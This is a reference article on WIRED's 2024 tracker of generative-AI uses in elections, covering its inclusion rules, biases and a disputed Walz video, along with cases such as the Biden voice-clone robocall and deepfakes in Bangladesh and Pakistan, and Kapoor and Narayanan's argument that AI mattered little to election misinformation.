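# The WIRED AI Elections Project: tracking generative AI in the 2024 elections

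## What WIRED tracked and how entries were chosen

The WIRED AI Elections Project was a public map and list of known uses of generative AI in and around the 2024 elections. Generative AI is software that produces text, images, audio or video on request. WIRED, an American technology magazine, launched the project on 30 May 2024 and added cases as the year went on. Each entry covered one use, which could be a single clip or a whole campaign.

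The project was an incident tracker, a list of reported cases that shows what kinds of use occurred but not how common they were. Other newsrooms, academics and civil society groups built trackers in the same period. The Center for Democracy and Technology, an American digital-rights group, later made them one of three case studies in its *Adaptation and Innovation* (2025).

### The election year and the new tools

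More than 60 countries had national elections scheduled for 2024. Estimates of their share of the world's population vary, presumably because they count different elections. The German Marshall Fund (GMF), a Washington think tank, put it at about 49% in *Spitting Images*, its tracker of election deepfakes. Brookings' *The impact of generative AI in a global election year* puts it at just over 41%, and the Atlantic Council (2024) at more than half. Victoria Turk, features director of the technology news site Rest of World, told the Global Investigative Journalism Network (GIJN) that more than two billion people were eligible to vote.

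Generative AI tools had been in general use for about eighteen months. OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, and the Abundance Institute, a technology-policy group that followed press coverage of AI and elections, traces the public alarm to that launch. Image generators and voice-cloning services spread during the same period. By 2024 an amateur could attempt at home the kind of convincing fake that had once required an editor or a mimic.

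Most of the alarm concerned deepfakes, which are audio, video or images made or altered with AI to show a person saying or doing something they did not. Before the New Hampshire presidential primary of January 2024, for instance, voters received phone calls in which a clone of President Joe Biden's voice urged them not to vote. A cheapfake misleads without AI, typically by cutting, slowing or relabelling real footage, though an actor posing as someone else can also produce one. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, Princeton computer scientists who later analysed WIRED's list, describe a cheapfake from India in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*. An editor cut the word "not" from a video in which the opposition politician Rahul Gandhi said his opponent would not win.

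Fakes can do harm even when nobody believes them, because they make it easier to dismiss genuine evidence as AI-generated. The advantage a person gains by doing this is called the liar's dividend. For example, a politician caught on tape can blame a voice clone, and the excuse becomes more plausible as the public hears about more clones.

In January 2024 the World Economic Forum called misinformation and disinformation the most severe short-term risk facing the world. In another ranking, which the Munich Security Conference cited in its *AI-pocalypse*, the Forum placed AI-generated misinformation and disinformation second among the risks likely to cause a global crisis that year. The conference's polling in the G7 countries, Brazil, China, India and South Africa found that public worry about both AI and hostile disinformation was rising steeply. In April The Washington Post warned in a headline,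 which the Atlantic Council quoted, that deepfakes threatened to upend elections and that no one could stop them.

Much of this rested on two predictions, that AI would increase the quantity of election misinformation and that it would improve its quality. *Don't Panic Yet*, a sceptical review of the evidence, examines both. Some researchers had doubts from the start. Kapoor and Narayanan had argued that the hard part of an influence operation is getting people to see the material, and that AI makes it cheaper to produce but not to distribute. In the spring of 2024, neither side had much evidence beyond scattered news stories, and a running list of cases was one way to gather them.

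### The launch

The WIRED reporter Vittoria Elliott pitched the project and introduced it on 30 May in *How AI is Impacting Elections Around the World* (2024). She started from the calendar of more than 60 elections and promised to track "every instance of AI's use in and around those campaigns". Nieman Lab's *Wired is tracking generative AI use in the 2024 elections* (2024) covered the tracker for other journalists four days later.

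WIRED launched the project with roughly 50 examples. Visitors could browse them on a world map or as cards, each with a short account of one case, and could submit cases of their own. WIRED watermarked the fakes it displayed. Without a watermark, a copy taken from the page could have been recirculated as genuine.

WIRED aimed to track "every instance" of generative AI use "in and around" the 2024 elections, which no newsroom could do. TheWIRED project's "in and around" criterion mattered more in practice, because under it WIRED included many entries that a narrower list of campaign deepfakes would have left out.

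### How a case became an entry

WIRED's published rules required an item to have appeared "in the wild", meaning in actual use, which excluded laboratory demonstrations and speculation about possible uses. WIRED also had to be highly certain that AI was involved, based on the context, an expert's analysis, or an admission by the maker.

The Biden robocall easily meets the criteria because voters received it and Steve Kramer, the political consultant behind it, admitted commissioning it. In many other entries, the users disclosed the AI themselves because they had nothing to hide, as when a political action committee launched a chatbot of its candidate or a foreign ministry presented an artificial spokesperson.

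Context is useful when a genuine recording is impossible. One entry concerns a video that "resurrected" Suharto, the Indonesian dictator, to support a politician allied to him. Suharto died in 2008, so the speech could not be archive footage. Context of this kind shows that an item is not what it appears to be, but it doesn't rule out a lookalike or an impressionist. Fact-checkers can stop once they know that a claim is false, whereas WIRED also had to know how the item was made. When the makers had not come forward and the context didn't show how they had made it, WIRED had to rely on expert analysis.

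WIRED also applied its "in the wild" test loosely. It listed a deepfake of the Senate candidate Kari Lake that a newsletter called Arizona Agenda made to teach its readers how easy deepfakes are to make. The deepfake was a demonstration, but the newsletter published it to voters during a campaign. WIRED also listed chatbots that gave users wrong answers about elections, although no clip was in circulation in those cases.

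WIRED included some cases from 2023, which appear in the list of entries that Kapoor and Narayanan compiled for their analysis, hosted by Princeton University. One is faked audio of a Slovak politician seeming to plan election interference, which circulated just before Slovakia voted in September 2023. Another is an AI-generated Vladimir Putin that asked the real one a question at a televised event in December 2023, three months before the Russian presidential election.

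WIRED also counted scams that used a politician's face, of which there are four. In one, a fake Justin Trudeau, then prime minister of Canada, promotes a fraud, although Canada held no national election that year. Kapoor and Narayanan regard such fraud, which seeks money rather than votes, as a separate problem from political misinformation, so anyone using the list to measure political misinformation has to exclude these entries.

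Fakes of celebrities qualified when they were made to talk about politics. The list includes a fake Eminem endorsing a South African opposition party and a fake Ranveer Singh, the Bollywood actor, criticising Prime Minister Narendra Modi. The images in the Singh clip could be ordinary footage, since Kapoor and Narayanan suggest that a voice actor could have dubbed an existing video instead. A clip qualified if AI was used for any part of it, including just a fake voice over a real face.

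WIRED generally listed fakes that crossed borders under the country whose voters they addressed. A fake of Donald Trump backing the former Pakistani prime minister Imran Khan is listed under Pakistan, and one of Biden threatening South Africa with sanctions is under South Africa. Iranian material about the American election is under the United States. Cases that targeted several countries, such as a scam that used both EU and British officials, are labelled "Multiple". A count by country therefore shows where people encountered the material, but is little guide to where it came from.

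### The biases WIRED named

WIRED acknowledged that its list was incomplete and lopsided, and named several reasons. They do not all distort the data in the same way.

The most obvious limitation is undercounting. A message in a private chat group may never reach a reporter, and some of the cases that do will fail the certainty test, so the total is a minimum. Kapoor and Narayanan found it surprisingly small and allowed that either deepfakes were a smaller problem than people had expected or many were missing from the count.

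WIRED also expected to catch the media that are easiest to spot, which affects the mix of entries as well as their number. People ridicule and then fact-check a clumsy video of a famous person, but they may not notice a good fake of a little-known local official, and machine-written text looks like any other text. The list will therefore make deceptive AI seem cruder than it was and underrepresent text compared with pictures and sound. Because people who use AI openly supply the proof that the certainty rule requires, while deceivers withhold it, openly declared uses probably make up a larger share of the list than of actual AI use in the elections.

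WIRED worked in English and included cases sent in by its readers, who live disproportionately in some countries. Both facts skew the entries toward the United States and other countries with a large English-language press. A short list for any other country is therefore weak evidence that little happened there, and differences in the number of entries between countries may reflect only how closely each was watched.

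All of these problems lead to missing entries. The certainty rule was meant to prevent the opposite mistake, listing something AI had not made, but it failed at least once.

### The actor in the database

Kapoor and Narayanan report that WIRED's database wrongly marked a video with a hired stage actor as AI-generated. They do not name the video, but their Princeton University table leaves two main candidates. For most of the deceptive entries, the table lists a way to make the same content without AI. They wrote "Stage actors" for a video that made accusations against Tim Walz, governor of Minnesota and the Democratic candidate for vice-president, and "Actors (acknowledged in the article too)" for an entry about a Russian bot network that targeted Moldova's president.

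The Walz video is the more likely of the two cases, though neither note is conclusive. The phrase in the essay is closest to the Walz note, and a good deal of independent evidence points to an actor in that video. But the column is for substitutes, so the Walz note, "Stage actors", may mean only that an actor could have done the job. The Moldovan note reads more like a statement of what happened. If it is, the article behind the entry already mentioned actors when WIRED listed the case, and the error was a simple misreading.

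The video appeared on X on 16 October 2024. In it, a man calling himself Matthew Metro, a former pupil at the school where Walz had taught, said Walz had groped and kissed him. The Washington Post found the real Metro in Hawaii (*Viral attack on Walz features fake former student making false claim*, 2024). He looked nothing like the man in the video and said he had never met Walz. By then, posts with the clip had at least five million views.

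The accusation was false and the man in the video was clearly an impostor, but it was much less clear how the video had been made. On 18 October, Check Your Fact's *Did A Former Student Accuse Tim Walz Of Sexual Assault?* (2024) concluded that the audio was AI-generated. Payne (2024), in *AI-Generated Video Does NOT Provide Authentic Claim About Purported Sexual Assault Allegation*, used several detection tools and concluded that the video itself was AI-generated. On Monday 21 October, WIRED published David Gilbert's *Russian Propaganda Unit Appears to Be Behind Spread of False Tim Walz...*, whose full headline is also the title of the entry. According to Raw Story, WIRED had also run the clip through "several deepfake detector tools" and concluded that it was AI-generated.

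The Anchorage Daily News' *Viral video attack on Tim Walz features fake former student* (2024), a syndicated version of the Post's story, reported the contrary view the same day. Hany Farid, a digital forensics specialist at Berkeley, told the Post that his team's tool had found no evidence of generative AI and that the clip was probably a cheapfake. Siwei Lyu of the University at Buffalo reported similar findings from his students' analyses and thought a face swap or altered lip movements unlikely. Oren Etzioni, whose non-profit TrueMedia built a popular detector, found significant manipulation in the audio but thought the visuals were most likely real.

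The poor quality of the file was part of the trouble. Viewers took distortions around the man's mouth for traces of AI, but Farid attributed them to compression. Andrew Lensen, an AI lecturer in Wellington, saw similar features as signs of AI. He told Williams (2024), in *Deepfake or cheapfake?*, that the teeth merged between frames, that the eyebrows moved out of step with the speech, and that low resolution is a common way to hide a deepfake. Farid, whom Williams also consulted, had tested voice, face and lip movements separately, and found only minor signs of AI in the voice and none in the rest. Williams concluded on 29 October that the makers had used either an impersonator or AI.

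American intelligence officials did not say whether AI was used either. Axios' *Russia was behind false social posts about Tim Walz* (2024) reported that on 22 October officials blamed Russia for the claims. Their statement, which The Washington Times (2024) quoted, referred to "several indicators of manipulation" but did not specify AI. Russian operators were known both to use AI and to stage scenes with performers. VERIFY, an American fact-checking service, reported that an October intelligence briefing described foreign actors who used each method.

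If this is the entry that Kapoor and Narayanan meant, "incorrectly" is somewhat too strong for the evidence. The experts left open the possibility that the video showed an actor whose voice had been altered with AI, which would still have met WIRED's rule because a false soundtrack was enough. But from 21 October at the latest, qualified people disagreed publicly about whether AI had played any part. That disagreement ruled out the high certainty that WIRED's own standard required, so WIRED should have left the video off the list or removed it.

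AI-generated media remains difficult to identify despite better software. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes tests of popular chatbots that Ahmed and colleagues at the Brennan Center, a New York law and policy institute, ran between February and August 2026. Most of the chatbots could not recognise AI-generated images, audio or video, even when they had produced the material themselves. Chatbots are not forensic detectors, but they are the tools many voters have available.

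## What the database recorded

WIRED's list had grown to 78 entries by the time Kapoor and Narayanan analysed it. Their table at Princeton University lists each entry's country and purpose, with a judgement on whether its maker meant to deceive. One of the latest entries is the Walz video of October 2024, and WIRED may have added cases after the two researchers copied the list.

### Countries and purposes

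The table names 22 countries. The United States has 24 entries, India has 10, Taiwan has 5, and Pakistan and Indonesia have 4 each. Britain, France, Mexico and South Africa have 3 each. Bangladesh, Moldova and Ukraine have 2 each, and ten other countries have one each. The remaining 3 entries are labeled "Multiple".

| Purpose | United States | India | Elsewhere | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Campaigning | 12 | 5 | 6 | 23 |
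| Sowing discord or confusion | 6 | 1 | 12 | 19 |
| Voting misinformation | 1 | 2 | 8 | 11 |
| Trolling or defamation | 1 | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| Overreliance on AI output | 3 | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| Scams | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Hateful rhetoric | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Propaganda | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Education, privacy, government messaging | 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Total | 24 | 10 | 44 | 78 |

Campaigning is the largest group, but 17 of its 23 entries come from the United States and India. Campaigning accounts for 6 of the 44 entries from other countries. Campaigns elsewhere may have used AI less, but the list's English-language bias could produce the same pattern.

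Kapoor and Narayanan assigned the purposes themselves, and some of their choices are debatable. They filed the video that resurrected Suharto under propaganda, but a South Indian party's resurrection of its dead leader under campaigning. The "voting misinformation" category is also broader than its name suggests. Only three of its eleven entries involved telling people not to vote or misleading them about who was standing. The others are mostly invented endorsements and statements, such as the fake Eminem in South Africa. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan count 22 campaigning uses, one fewer than the table contains.

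The three entries about voting itself are the Biden robocall, a fake withdrawal in Bangladesh and a series of boycott calls in Pakistan.

### The Biden robocall

The robocall is probably the best documented entry, because investigators obtained the emails and payment records behind it. The Federal Communications Commission, the American telecoms regulator, fined Steve Kramer for the operation, and its *Forfeiture Order* (2024) reconstructs it almost hour by hour.

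On Friday 19 January 2024 Kramer, who claimed to have worked on campaigns in 38 states, asked the company Voice Broadcasting to make about 25,000 automated calls that Sunday. At 8:57 on Saturday morning he emailed a script he had written to Carpenter, an acquaintance who was a street magician in New Orleans. Kramer had included the word "malarkey" because he considered it Biden's catchphrase. Carpenter fed the script to ElevenLabs' voice-cloning software and returned two versions at 10:13. Kramer's father sent Carpenter $150. Carpenter later told NBC News, in a report reproduced by the AI Incident Database, that the audio had cost him $1 and taken less than 20 minutes.

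Kramer wanted the calls to show a New Hampshire number, because residents would be more likely to pick up, and he wanted one connected with the campaign to write Biden's name on the ballot. (Biden was not on it because his party had not sanctioned the state's early primary date.) He searched federal campaign filings and found a number for the treasurer of the committee behind the write-in effort. Voice Broadcasting made the calls appear to come from that number. With Kramer's permission, it also added a closing line telling people to call the number if they wanted no more calls, so anyone who tried to opt out would have reached the treasurer.

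The message asked Democrats to "save your vote for the November election", falsely implying that they could not vote in both the primary and the general election. Voice Broadcasting had placed 9,581 calls by 7:12 on Sunday evening. Kramer told investigators that he had sent the message to 5,000 people, and his original order was for 25,000. The FCC's figure of 9,581 is the best of the three because it came from a company in the chain that carried the calls. It counts all calls placed, including any that reached an answering machine, so it does not show how many people listened.

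Kramer said he had meant to warn the country about AI. *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden* (Ramer, 2025) reports his testimony that the calls were to be his "one good deed this year". The authorities disagreed, and he faced three separate proceedings.

The FCC fined him $6 million in September 2024 for sending a false caller ID with intent to defraud or cause harm. That is an offence whatever voice is used, but the cloned voice served as further evidence of his intent. On 8 February, the FCC had confirmed that existing restrictions on calls with an "artificial or prerecorded voice" covered AI clones. Lingo Telecom, which put some of the calls onto the network, settled with the FCC for $1 million.

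The New Hampshire Department of Justice (2024) announced 13 felony counts of voter suppression and 13 misdemeanour counts of impersonating a candidate against Kramer, one of each for each of 13 residents who had received the call. Eleven of each went to trial, and in June 2025 the jury acquitted him of them all. According to Ramer, Kramer's lawyers argued that the primary was an unsanctioned straw poll to which the suppression law did not apply, that the message never gave Biden's name, and that Biden was not a declared candidate. None of these arguments depended on whether AI or a human impersonator had produced the voice.

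Kramer lost the League of Women Voters' civil suit by default because he did not appear. In November 2025, a federal judge ordered him to pay $7,500 to each of three voters and barred him from similar conduct nationwide. He told the press that he would not pay (Insurance Journal, 2025). He had also refused to pay the FCC.

### The candidates who had not withdrawn

Bangladesh voted on 7 January 2024, two weeks before the New Hampshire calls. The table has one entry for a video of a politician appearing to drop out of the race, but there were two such videos. Both showed women running as independents, Abdullah Nahid Nigar in the Gaibandha-1 constituency and Beauty Begum in Bogura-2.

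Raso examined the Nigar video for the Bangladeshi fact-checking group Dismislab in *Fake News of Candidate withdrawing from election circulated on Facebook*. The video's maker had taken a still photograph from her Facebook profile, animated it and added a synthetic voice. The lips did not match the words, and the voice did not resemble hers. According to the caption, she was withdrawing out of respect for the prime minister's decision and asking her supporters to vote for Shamim Haider Patwari of the Jatiya Party. That detail made the story more plausible than the video did, because the ruling Awami League had withdrawn its own candidate from the seat under an agreement with Patwari's party.

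A Facebook page posing as Nigar's and another called Gaibandha Gazette carried the Nigar video. A page called Bornil Bogura carried the Begum video. Aman noted in *How disinformation played during the Bangladesh national election* that Gaibandha Gazette and Bornil Bogura had opened on the same day and that the wording of the two videos was remarkably similar. Both videos also favoured a Jatiya Party candidate. This suggests a single operator, although neither Dismislab report names one or identifies the software. The evidence does not show that the party was involved.

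It is hard to tell how many people saw the videos or believed them. The two constituencies had about 720,000 voters who could have been misled. The fake page in Nigar's name had four likes when her real pages warned about it. Raso and Aman both took comments such as "Good initiative taken" as a sign that viewers believed the announcement, though a rival's supporters might have written the same thing. Nigar won. Begum lost by fewer than 3,000 votes, and BOOM (2024), an Indian fact-checking site, thought it might be impossible to establish whether the video had contributed to her defeat. BOOM dates both videos to the eve of the poll, while Raso dates Nigar's to polling day. Either way, the candidates had only hours to deny the announcements.

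People also faked candidates' withdrawals without AI. Aman describes a fake news card that announced one candidate's withdrawal, a counterfeit Facebook account that announced another's, and a third candidate who said someone had hacked his real account to post that he had withdrawn. Both methods continued before the 2026 election. Rahman reports for Dismislab that an AI-generated video falsely showed an independent candidate in Narayanganj-2 withdrawing, and that false claims about other candidates' withdrawals spread through ordinary posts.

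### Imran Khan's voice, used by both sides

Pakistan's former prime minister Imran Khan was in prison throughout the campaign of early 2024, while the authorities arrested other leaders of his party, Pakistan Tehreek-e-Insaf (PTI). He still campaigned through a clone of his voice, which PTI used to deliver a speech at an online rally on 17 December 2023. The party labelled the speech as AI, according to Global Voices (2024). *In the “Year of Elections,” Is AI on the Ballot?* (Ali, 2024) puts the audience at more than a million.

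WIRED listed the victory speech that the clone gave after the vote on 8 February. Sloan (2024), in *Things are absolutely bonkers in Pakistan right now*, wrote that Khan's party had won the election, which overstates the result. The candidates the party backed, who stood as independents, took 93 of 264 seats by the count of Soch Fact Check, a Pakistani verification site. That was more than any rival but well short of a majority. Kapoor and Narayanan put the speech under sowing discord or confusion, though campaigning would have been a better label. Of the 19 entries in that category, it is the only one they did not judge deceptive.

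Unknown people used the same technique against Khan. Just before the vote, clips circulated in which he and his candidates seemed to call for a boycott, although PTI was urging its voters to turn out. One fake of Khan drew more than 175,000 views, some of them after PTI disowned it, according to VOA, the American state broadcaster. BOOM examined audio in which Khan announces a boycott from jail and concluded that it came from an AI voice tool. In another video, the candidate Raja Basharat seemed to relay boycott orders from Khan; an AFP report in The Express Tribune put its views at nearly 130,000. On 7 February an account called "PTI Insider" posted a clip in which a third politician, Yasmin Rashid, seemed to withdraw from her contest. Soch Fact Check found that the clip was AI-generated and that she was still running. PTI had accustomed its supporters to hearing an AI version of Khan's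 voice, so an artificial sound would no longer have shown them that a clip was fake.

The table correctly places the boycott deepfakes in Pakistan, although WIRED's own retrospective on the year places them in Bangladesh. Fact-checkers and news agencies documented fakes of at least three politicians in Pakistan calling for a boycott, which fits the entry's description of a "series". Bangladesh had one such clip, checked by BOOM, in which a Dhaka police chief appeared to urge a boycott. But the Bangladeshi opposition was already asking its supporters to boycott that election, whereas PTI wanted its supporters in Pakistan to vote.

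### Campaigning with declared AI

Indian politicians used AI mainly to reach more voters than they could meet, and to speak to them in languages they did not know. In the newsletter that announced WIRED's project, Elliott (2024) describes voters receiving personalised, AI-generated phone calls on behalf of local candidates. Another entry covers Prime Minister Narendra Modi's use of a tool that translated his speech in real time during the campaign.

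Neither practice began in 2024. On 7 February 2020, the day before Delhi voted, videos appeared of Manoj Tiwari, a leader of Modi's party, attacking the city's government in Hindi, English and a Haryana dialect. He had recorded only the Hindi one. In the others, according to BOOM, an algorithm trained on footage of his speeches matched his lips to words he never spoke. By 2024, Indian parties were using voice-cloning apps for the same purpose.

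Kapoor and Narayanan judged both the calls and the translation non-deceptive, but the case for the translation is stronger. Modi had made the speech, and the software changed only its language. The candidate in a personalised call may never have spoken to the voter, but a voter who hears a familiar voice use their name could reasonably think he had. Whether the call misleads them depends on what it discloses, which can vary between campaigns. WIRED put the whole practice into one entry, and the table has one verdict for it.

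American candidates also used AI to communicate with voters. Jason Palmer, a little-known Democrat, sent personalised AI messages to voters in American Samoa and then beat Biden in the territory's primary. A Californian candidate who had lost his voice to laryngitis typed what he wanted to say at meet-and-greets, and a clone of his voice read it out. Kapoor and Narayanan cite the clone as an example of a deepfake that improved the information available to voters.

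Prabowo Subianto, Indonesia's defence minister and a former general whom critics accuse of human rights abuses, won the presidency after a campaign that used an AI-generated cartoon to make him look cuddly. Nobody could have mistaken the cartoon for a photograph, so it deceived no one in the ordinary sense, but it still helped present him to voters as a gentler man than his critics described. In a footnote, Kapoor and Narayanan call the avatar a long-established type of propaganda that would have cost very little to draw by hand. They argue that its influence depends on how free the press is to present a competing picture.

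Elliott wrote that TikTok videos featuring the image had more than 19 billion views, by far the largest figure for any case described here. That is more than 60 views for every person in Indonesia, which is more plausible for everything posted under a popular hashtag than for videos showing one cartoon. The figure also counts plays rather than people. It is safer to say that the image was extremely widespread.

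Prabowo also appears in an entry that the researchers did judge deceptive, a deepfake in which he seems to speak Arabic. Modi had used a similar method openly, so his audience could know that software was translating him. The Arabic video presented Prabowo as able to speak the language himself, in a country with a large Muslim majority.

### Artificial faces for people at risk

In two entries, AI replaced people whom a government might have punished. Venezuelan journalists used avatars to present real news about the protests that followed the 2024 election, so that no reporter had to appear on screen. Kapoor and Narayanan list this as the only case of AI used for privacy and count it, like the Californian candidate's voice, among the uses that helped voters.

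The Belarusian entry is a fake AI candidate that stood in for dissidents. According to the entry's title, it was running for president, although the country's national vote in 2024 was for parliament. The table lists it under campaigning, along with the AI candidates for mayor in Wyoming and for a seat in the British Parliament. Those two were novelties in places where people could stand for office openly, while the Belarusian candidate drew attention to the people who were missing from the ballot.

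### Errors that nobody intended

Four of the five entries under overreliance are about chatbots that gave users wrong answers. Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, spread false information about whether Kamala Harris was eligible to be on the ballot after she replaced Biden as the Democratic candidate. Meta's Llama 3 got facts wrong about Project 2025, a conservative plan for the next administration. The other two chatbot entries cover the European elections, one about Microsoft's Copilot alone and one about Copilot, Google's Gemini and ChatGPT. The fifth entry is an AI-written news site aimed at the American election. It fits the category poorly, since a reader who comes across a news site has not chosen to rely on AI.

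The chatbot cases differ from the rest of the list in how they reach people. Many people see the same deepfake, and a fact-checker can find it and rebut it. A chatbot answers each user privately and may answer the next one differently. An entry for a chatbot therefore records that someone noticed a fault, but there is no equivalent of a view count to show how many voters it misinformed. Users may also be more inclined to trust a chatbot's reply than a clip they didn't look for, because they asked the question.

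Kapoor and Narayanan blame the limits of the technology and the companies' failure to make those limits clear. Late in the American campaign, Google and OpenAI stopped their chatbots from answering election questions, but Perplexity's AI search engine kept answering them, and the company maintained that it was highly accurate.

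## Whether the recorded uses affected elections

WIRED collected cases but did not try to measure their effects. In a December 2024 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan used WIRED's list to argue that political misinformation is not an AI problem. They found that half of the recorded uses were not deceptive, and that anyone could have produced the other half cheaply without AI. They added that misinformation succeeds because people want it, so increasing the supply has little effect.

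### Half of the entries

Kapoor and Narayanan checked whether the maker of each entry meant viewers to believe something false, which they call deceptive intent. This included a fake of a candidate saying something he never said, but not parody, a candidate's openly translated speech, or a chatbot's wrong answer to a sincere question. They found deceptive intent in 39 of the 78 entries.

The essay originally claimed that most AI use was not deceptive, but the two researchers later corrected this. In the correction, they noted that excluding the four scams, which were all deceptive and had little to do with politics, raises the non-deceptive share to 39 of 74, a narrow majority of 53%.

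The majority also disappears if the chatbot errors are excluded. A chatbot that gets an election rule wrong has no intentions, so its mistake is poor evidence of how political actors use AI. Removing the four chatbot entries leaves 35 of 70. Also removing the AI-written news site in the same category leaves 34 of 69, or 49%.

Some of the verdicts are hard to reconcile. In the Princeton University table, deepfake pornography of the congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and a fake of a Pakistani politician belly dancing count as non-deceptive, while fake pictures of Kamala Harris as a sex worker count as deceptive. This may be because the Harris pictures amounted to a claim about her life, whereas pornographers may not care whether viewers believe what they see. It is harder to explain why a video that "falsely shows" Rahul Gandhi being sworn in as prime minister counts as non-deceptive campaigning.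 Three entries about hateful images from far-right parties in France, Italy and Germany also count as non-deceptive.

Some of the non-deceptive half could still do harm, and Kapoor and Narayanan do not claim otherwise. They discuss the chatbot errors at some length and call non-consensual images a real danger that lies outside their subject. Removing the five overreliance entries, the three hateful ones and the two sexualised fakes from the non-deceptive half leaves 29 of the 74 entries, or 39%.

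Their finding about campaigning is more reliable. They report that 19 of 22 campaigning uses were meant to improve campaign material rather than to mislead, and the share in their table is almost the same, at 20 of 23. The three deceptive entries are fake pictures of Donald Trump with Black voters, fake pictures of Joe Biden in military fatigues, and the "Swifties for Trump" images.

Intent to deceive is also a poor guide to whether a fake influenced anyone. *Generative Propaganda* (Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 72 people in Taiwan and India, including fact-checkers, officials, influencers and political consultants. One Indian consultant, Ritwick Shrivastav, said he had deliberately made an image of a candidate cartoonish so that viewers would know it was artificial, and that people who liked the message did not care. The cartoon of Prabowo in Indonesia worked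 the same way. If AI did change votes in 2024, some of that effect may have come from the half of the recorded uses that deceived nobody.

### What the fakes would have cost without AI

Kapoor and Narayanan also looked up what each of the 39 deceptive entries would have cost using older methods. They concluded that none would have cost more than a few hundred dollars.

Kapoor and Narayanan's "Swifties for Trump" example is a set of images that Trump shared on Truth Social, his social network. The images implied that Taylor Swift had endorsed him and that her fans were turning out for him in large numbers. Some were AI-generated pictures of women in "Swifties for Trump" T-shirts, one of them labeled "satire". Another showed Swift in front of an American flag, asking people to vote for Trump, and they could not tell whether it was made with AI or ordinary editing software. Two were real photographs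 of a Trump supporter who also liked Swift.

An editor could have put the endorsement on an existing photograph of Swift. For the fans, the table's alternative is handing out T-shirts at a rally for $200. That buys twenty shirts at $10 each, enough for a convincing photograph. The estimate depends on having a rally and a willing crowd, and Trump had plenty of both. AI therefore saved him very little, and the images spread because he posted them. Similarly, the voice clone in the Biden robocall cost $1, compared with $200 an hour for a voice actor, but either one needed a calling company to reach voters.

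The argument is convincing for a single picture, clip or recording. An hour each from a voice actor, a video editor and a Photoshop expert comes to $300 at the table's prices. But the total depends on how much material an operation needs. For the Iranian and Rwandan influence campaigns, which produced text, the table lists a $99-a-year website that generates synonyms and an editor at $9 to $24 a page. Editing 500 pages would cost $4,500 to $12,000. A government can easily afford that, but it is well above a few hundred dollars.

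The argument is weakest for personalised contact. India's AI phone calls addressed voters individually, so no single recording could have replaced them. A hundred thousand one-minute calls take about 1,670 hours, which would cost more than $330,000 at the table's rate for a voice actor and $33,000 at a tenth of that rate. Kapoor and Narayanan priced only the deceptive entries, not these calls. Their estimate shows that AI was unnecessary for the deceptions WIRED found, but not that it makes little difference to what a campaign can afford.

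Daepp and colleagues agree that older methods could often achieve the same realism. Their interviewees valued AI for other reasons, such as working in several languages, turning text into video and avoiding detection. An Indian influencer explained that fact-checkers notice a paid campaign when many accounts post the same caption, and that ChatGPT varies the wording where human writers do not. In Taiwan, Ethan Tu, who founded a popular online forum, grew suspicious of accounts that were arguing there while also arguing in fluent English in the United States. The interviewees were close to the work, but their testimony cannot show how many voters such operations reached. They describe a use of AI that is hard to detect from individual posts and so is likely to be missing from WIRED's list.

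### Cheapfakes and the demand for misinformation

Kapoor and Narayanan cite three comparisons in which cheapfakes outnumbered AI fakes, which suggests that AI was not essential to deception in 2024. The News Literacy Project, an American education group, found cheapfakes seven times as often as AI-generated content in its collection of false claims about the US election. An Indian fact-checker reviewed about ten times as many cheapfakes and conventional edits as deepfakes. In Bangladesh, the ratio was more than twenty to one.

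The American collection also shows that a falsehood needs little technology. The News Literacy Project's *News literacy takeaways from the Misinformation Dashboard* reports that the final collection held 941 items, 6% of which involved AI. The most common tactic, used in 147 items, was to assert something without evidence. Nearly a fifth of the items exaggerated a candidate's popularity, and Swift was the celebrity their makers used most often. "Swifties for Trump" was thus one of many false claims about endorsements and crowd sizes, most of which did not involve AI.

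Before the Philippine midterm elections of May 2025, Vera Files' *AI fakery rises, but cheapfakes still rule the race* reported that AI fakes were becoming more frequent and more deceptive, but that simpler manipulations were still the more widespread threat. All of these counts depend on what fact-checkers chose to examine. They also don't measure the effects of the fakes, and one well-timed fake could have more effect than many forgettable ones.

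Kapoor and Narayanan attribute the success of crude fakes to demand. People look for information that fits their beliefs and are less critical of it. Some share it knowing it is false. A successful falsehood therefore mostly reaches people who already agree with its message, and they do not need a polished video to accept it. Opponents will reject it however good it looks. If AI multiplies the supply of falsehoods, the new material will compete for the attention of the same small group of partisans.

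The two researchers think this account applies best to close races in polarised countries, where the main parties can reach voters equally well and people who want misinformation already have as much as they can consume. It may apply less well in a country with weaker media or one dominant party.

The account also fits some of WIRED's most worrying entries poorly. The boycott deepfakes in Pakistan and the false withdrawals in Bangladesh targeted the victim's own supporters. They gave these voters a false instruction in the voice or name of someone they trusted, shortly before they had to act on it, without asking them to accept an opponent's views. Such a message can work even if nobody wants it, and its quality may matter a good deal. Cheapfakes can also deliver false instructions, as the counterfeit accounts in Bangladesh did, but here AI adds little because substitutes are available rather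 than because demand is lacking.

### WIRED's verdict on the year

WIRED's *The Year of the AI Election Wasn't Quite What Everyone Expected*, published on 26 December 2024, drew on experts who thought the fear of deepfakes misleading voters had proved largely unfounded. Many campaigns had avoided deceptive AI because the technology was complicated and the law uncertain. They had used AI to write campaign material, translate speeches and help with strategy, and these uses had especially helped small campaigns.

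Scott Brennen, who directs New York University's Center on Technology Policy, told WIRED that much of this use was hidden. A campaign has little reason to mention that a chatbot drafted its fundraising emails, which makes such use hard for an incident tracker to record. *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (2026) later supported him with evidence that American campaigns are using more AI and not always disclosing it, although nearly half of the states now require disclosure of materially deceptive AI content about elections.

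WIRED also reported on the liar's dividend, the benefit people get from dismissing real evidence as fake. Witness, a human-rights group that helps to examine suspected deepfakes, found that about a third of its cases were denials of real events. Witness sees only material that somebody has already questioned, so its figure doesn't measure how often politicians deny genuine recordings in general. PolitiFact's *Not the AI election* describes two American examples, both from Trump, who falsely said that a montage of his gaffes and a crowd of Harris supporters were AI-generated. WIRED's rules kept such denials off its list because they don't involve generative AI, so a tracker of AI use would miss this harm even if it found every fake.

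### The Slovak recording

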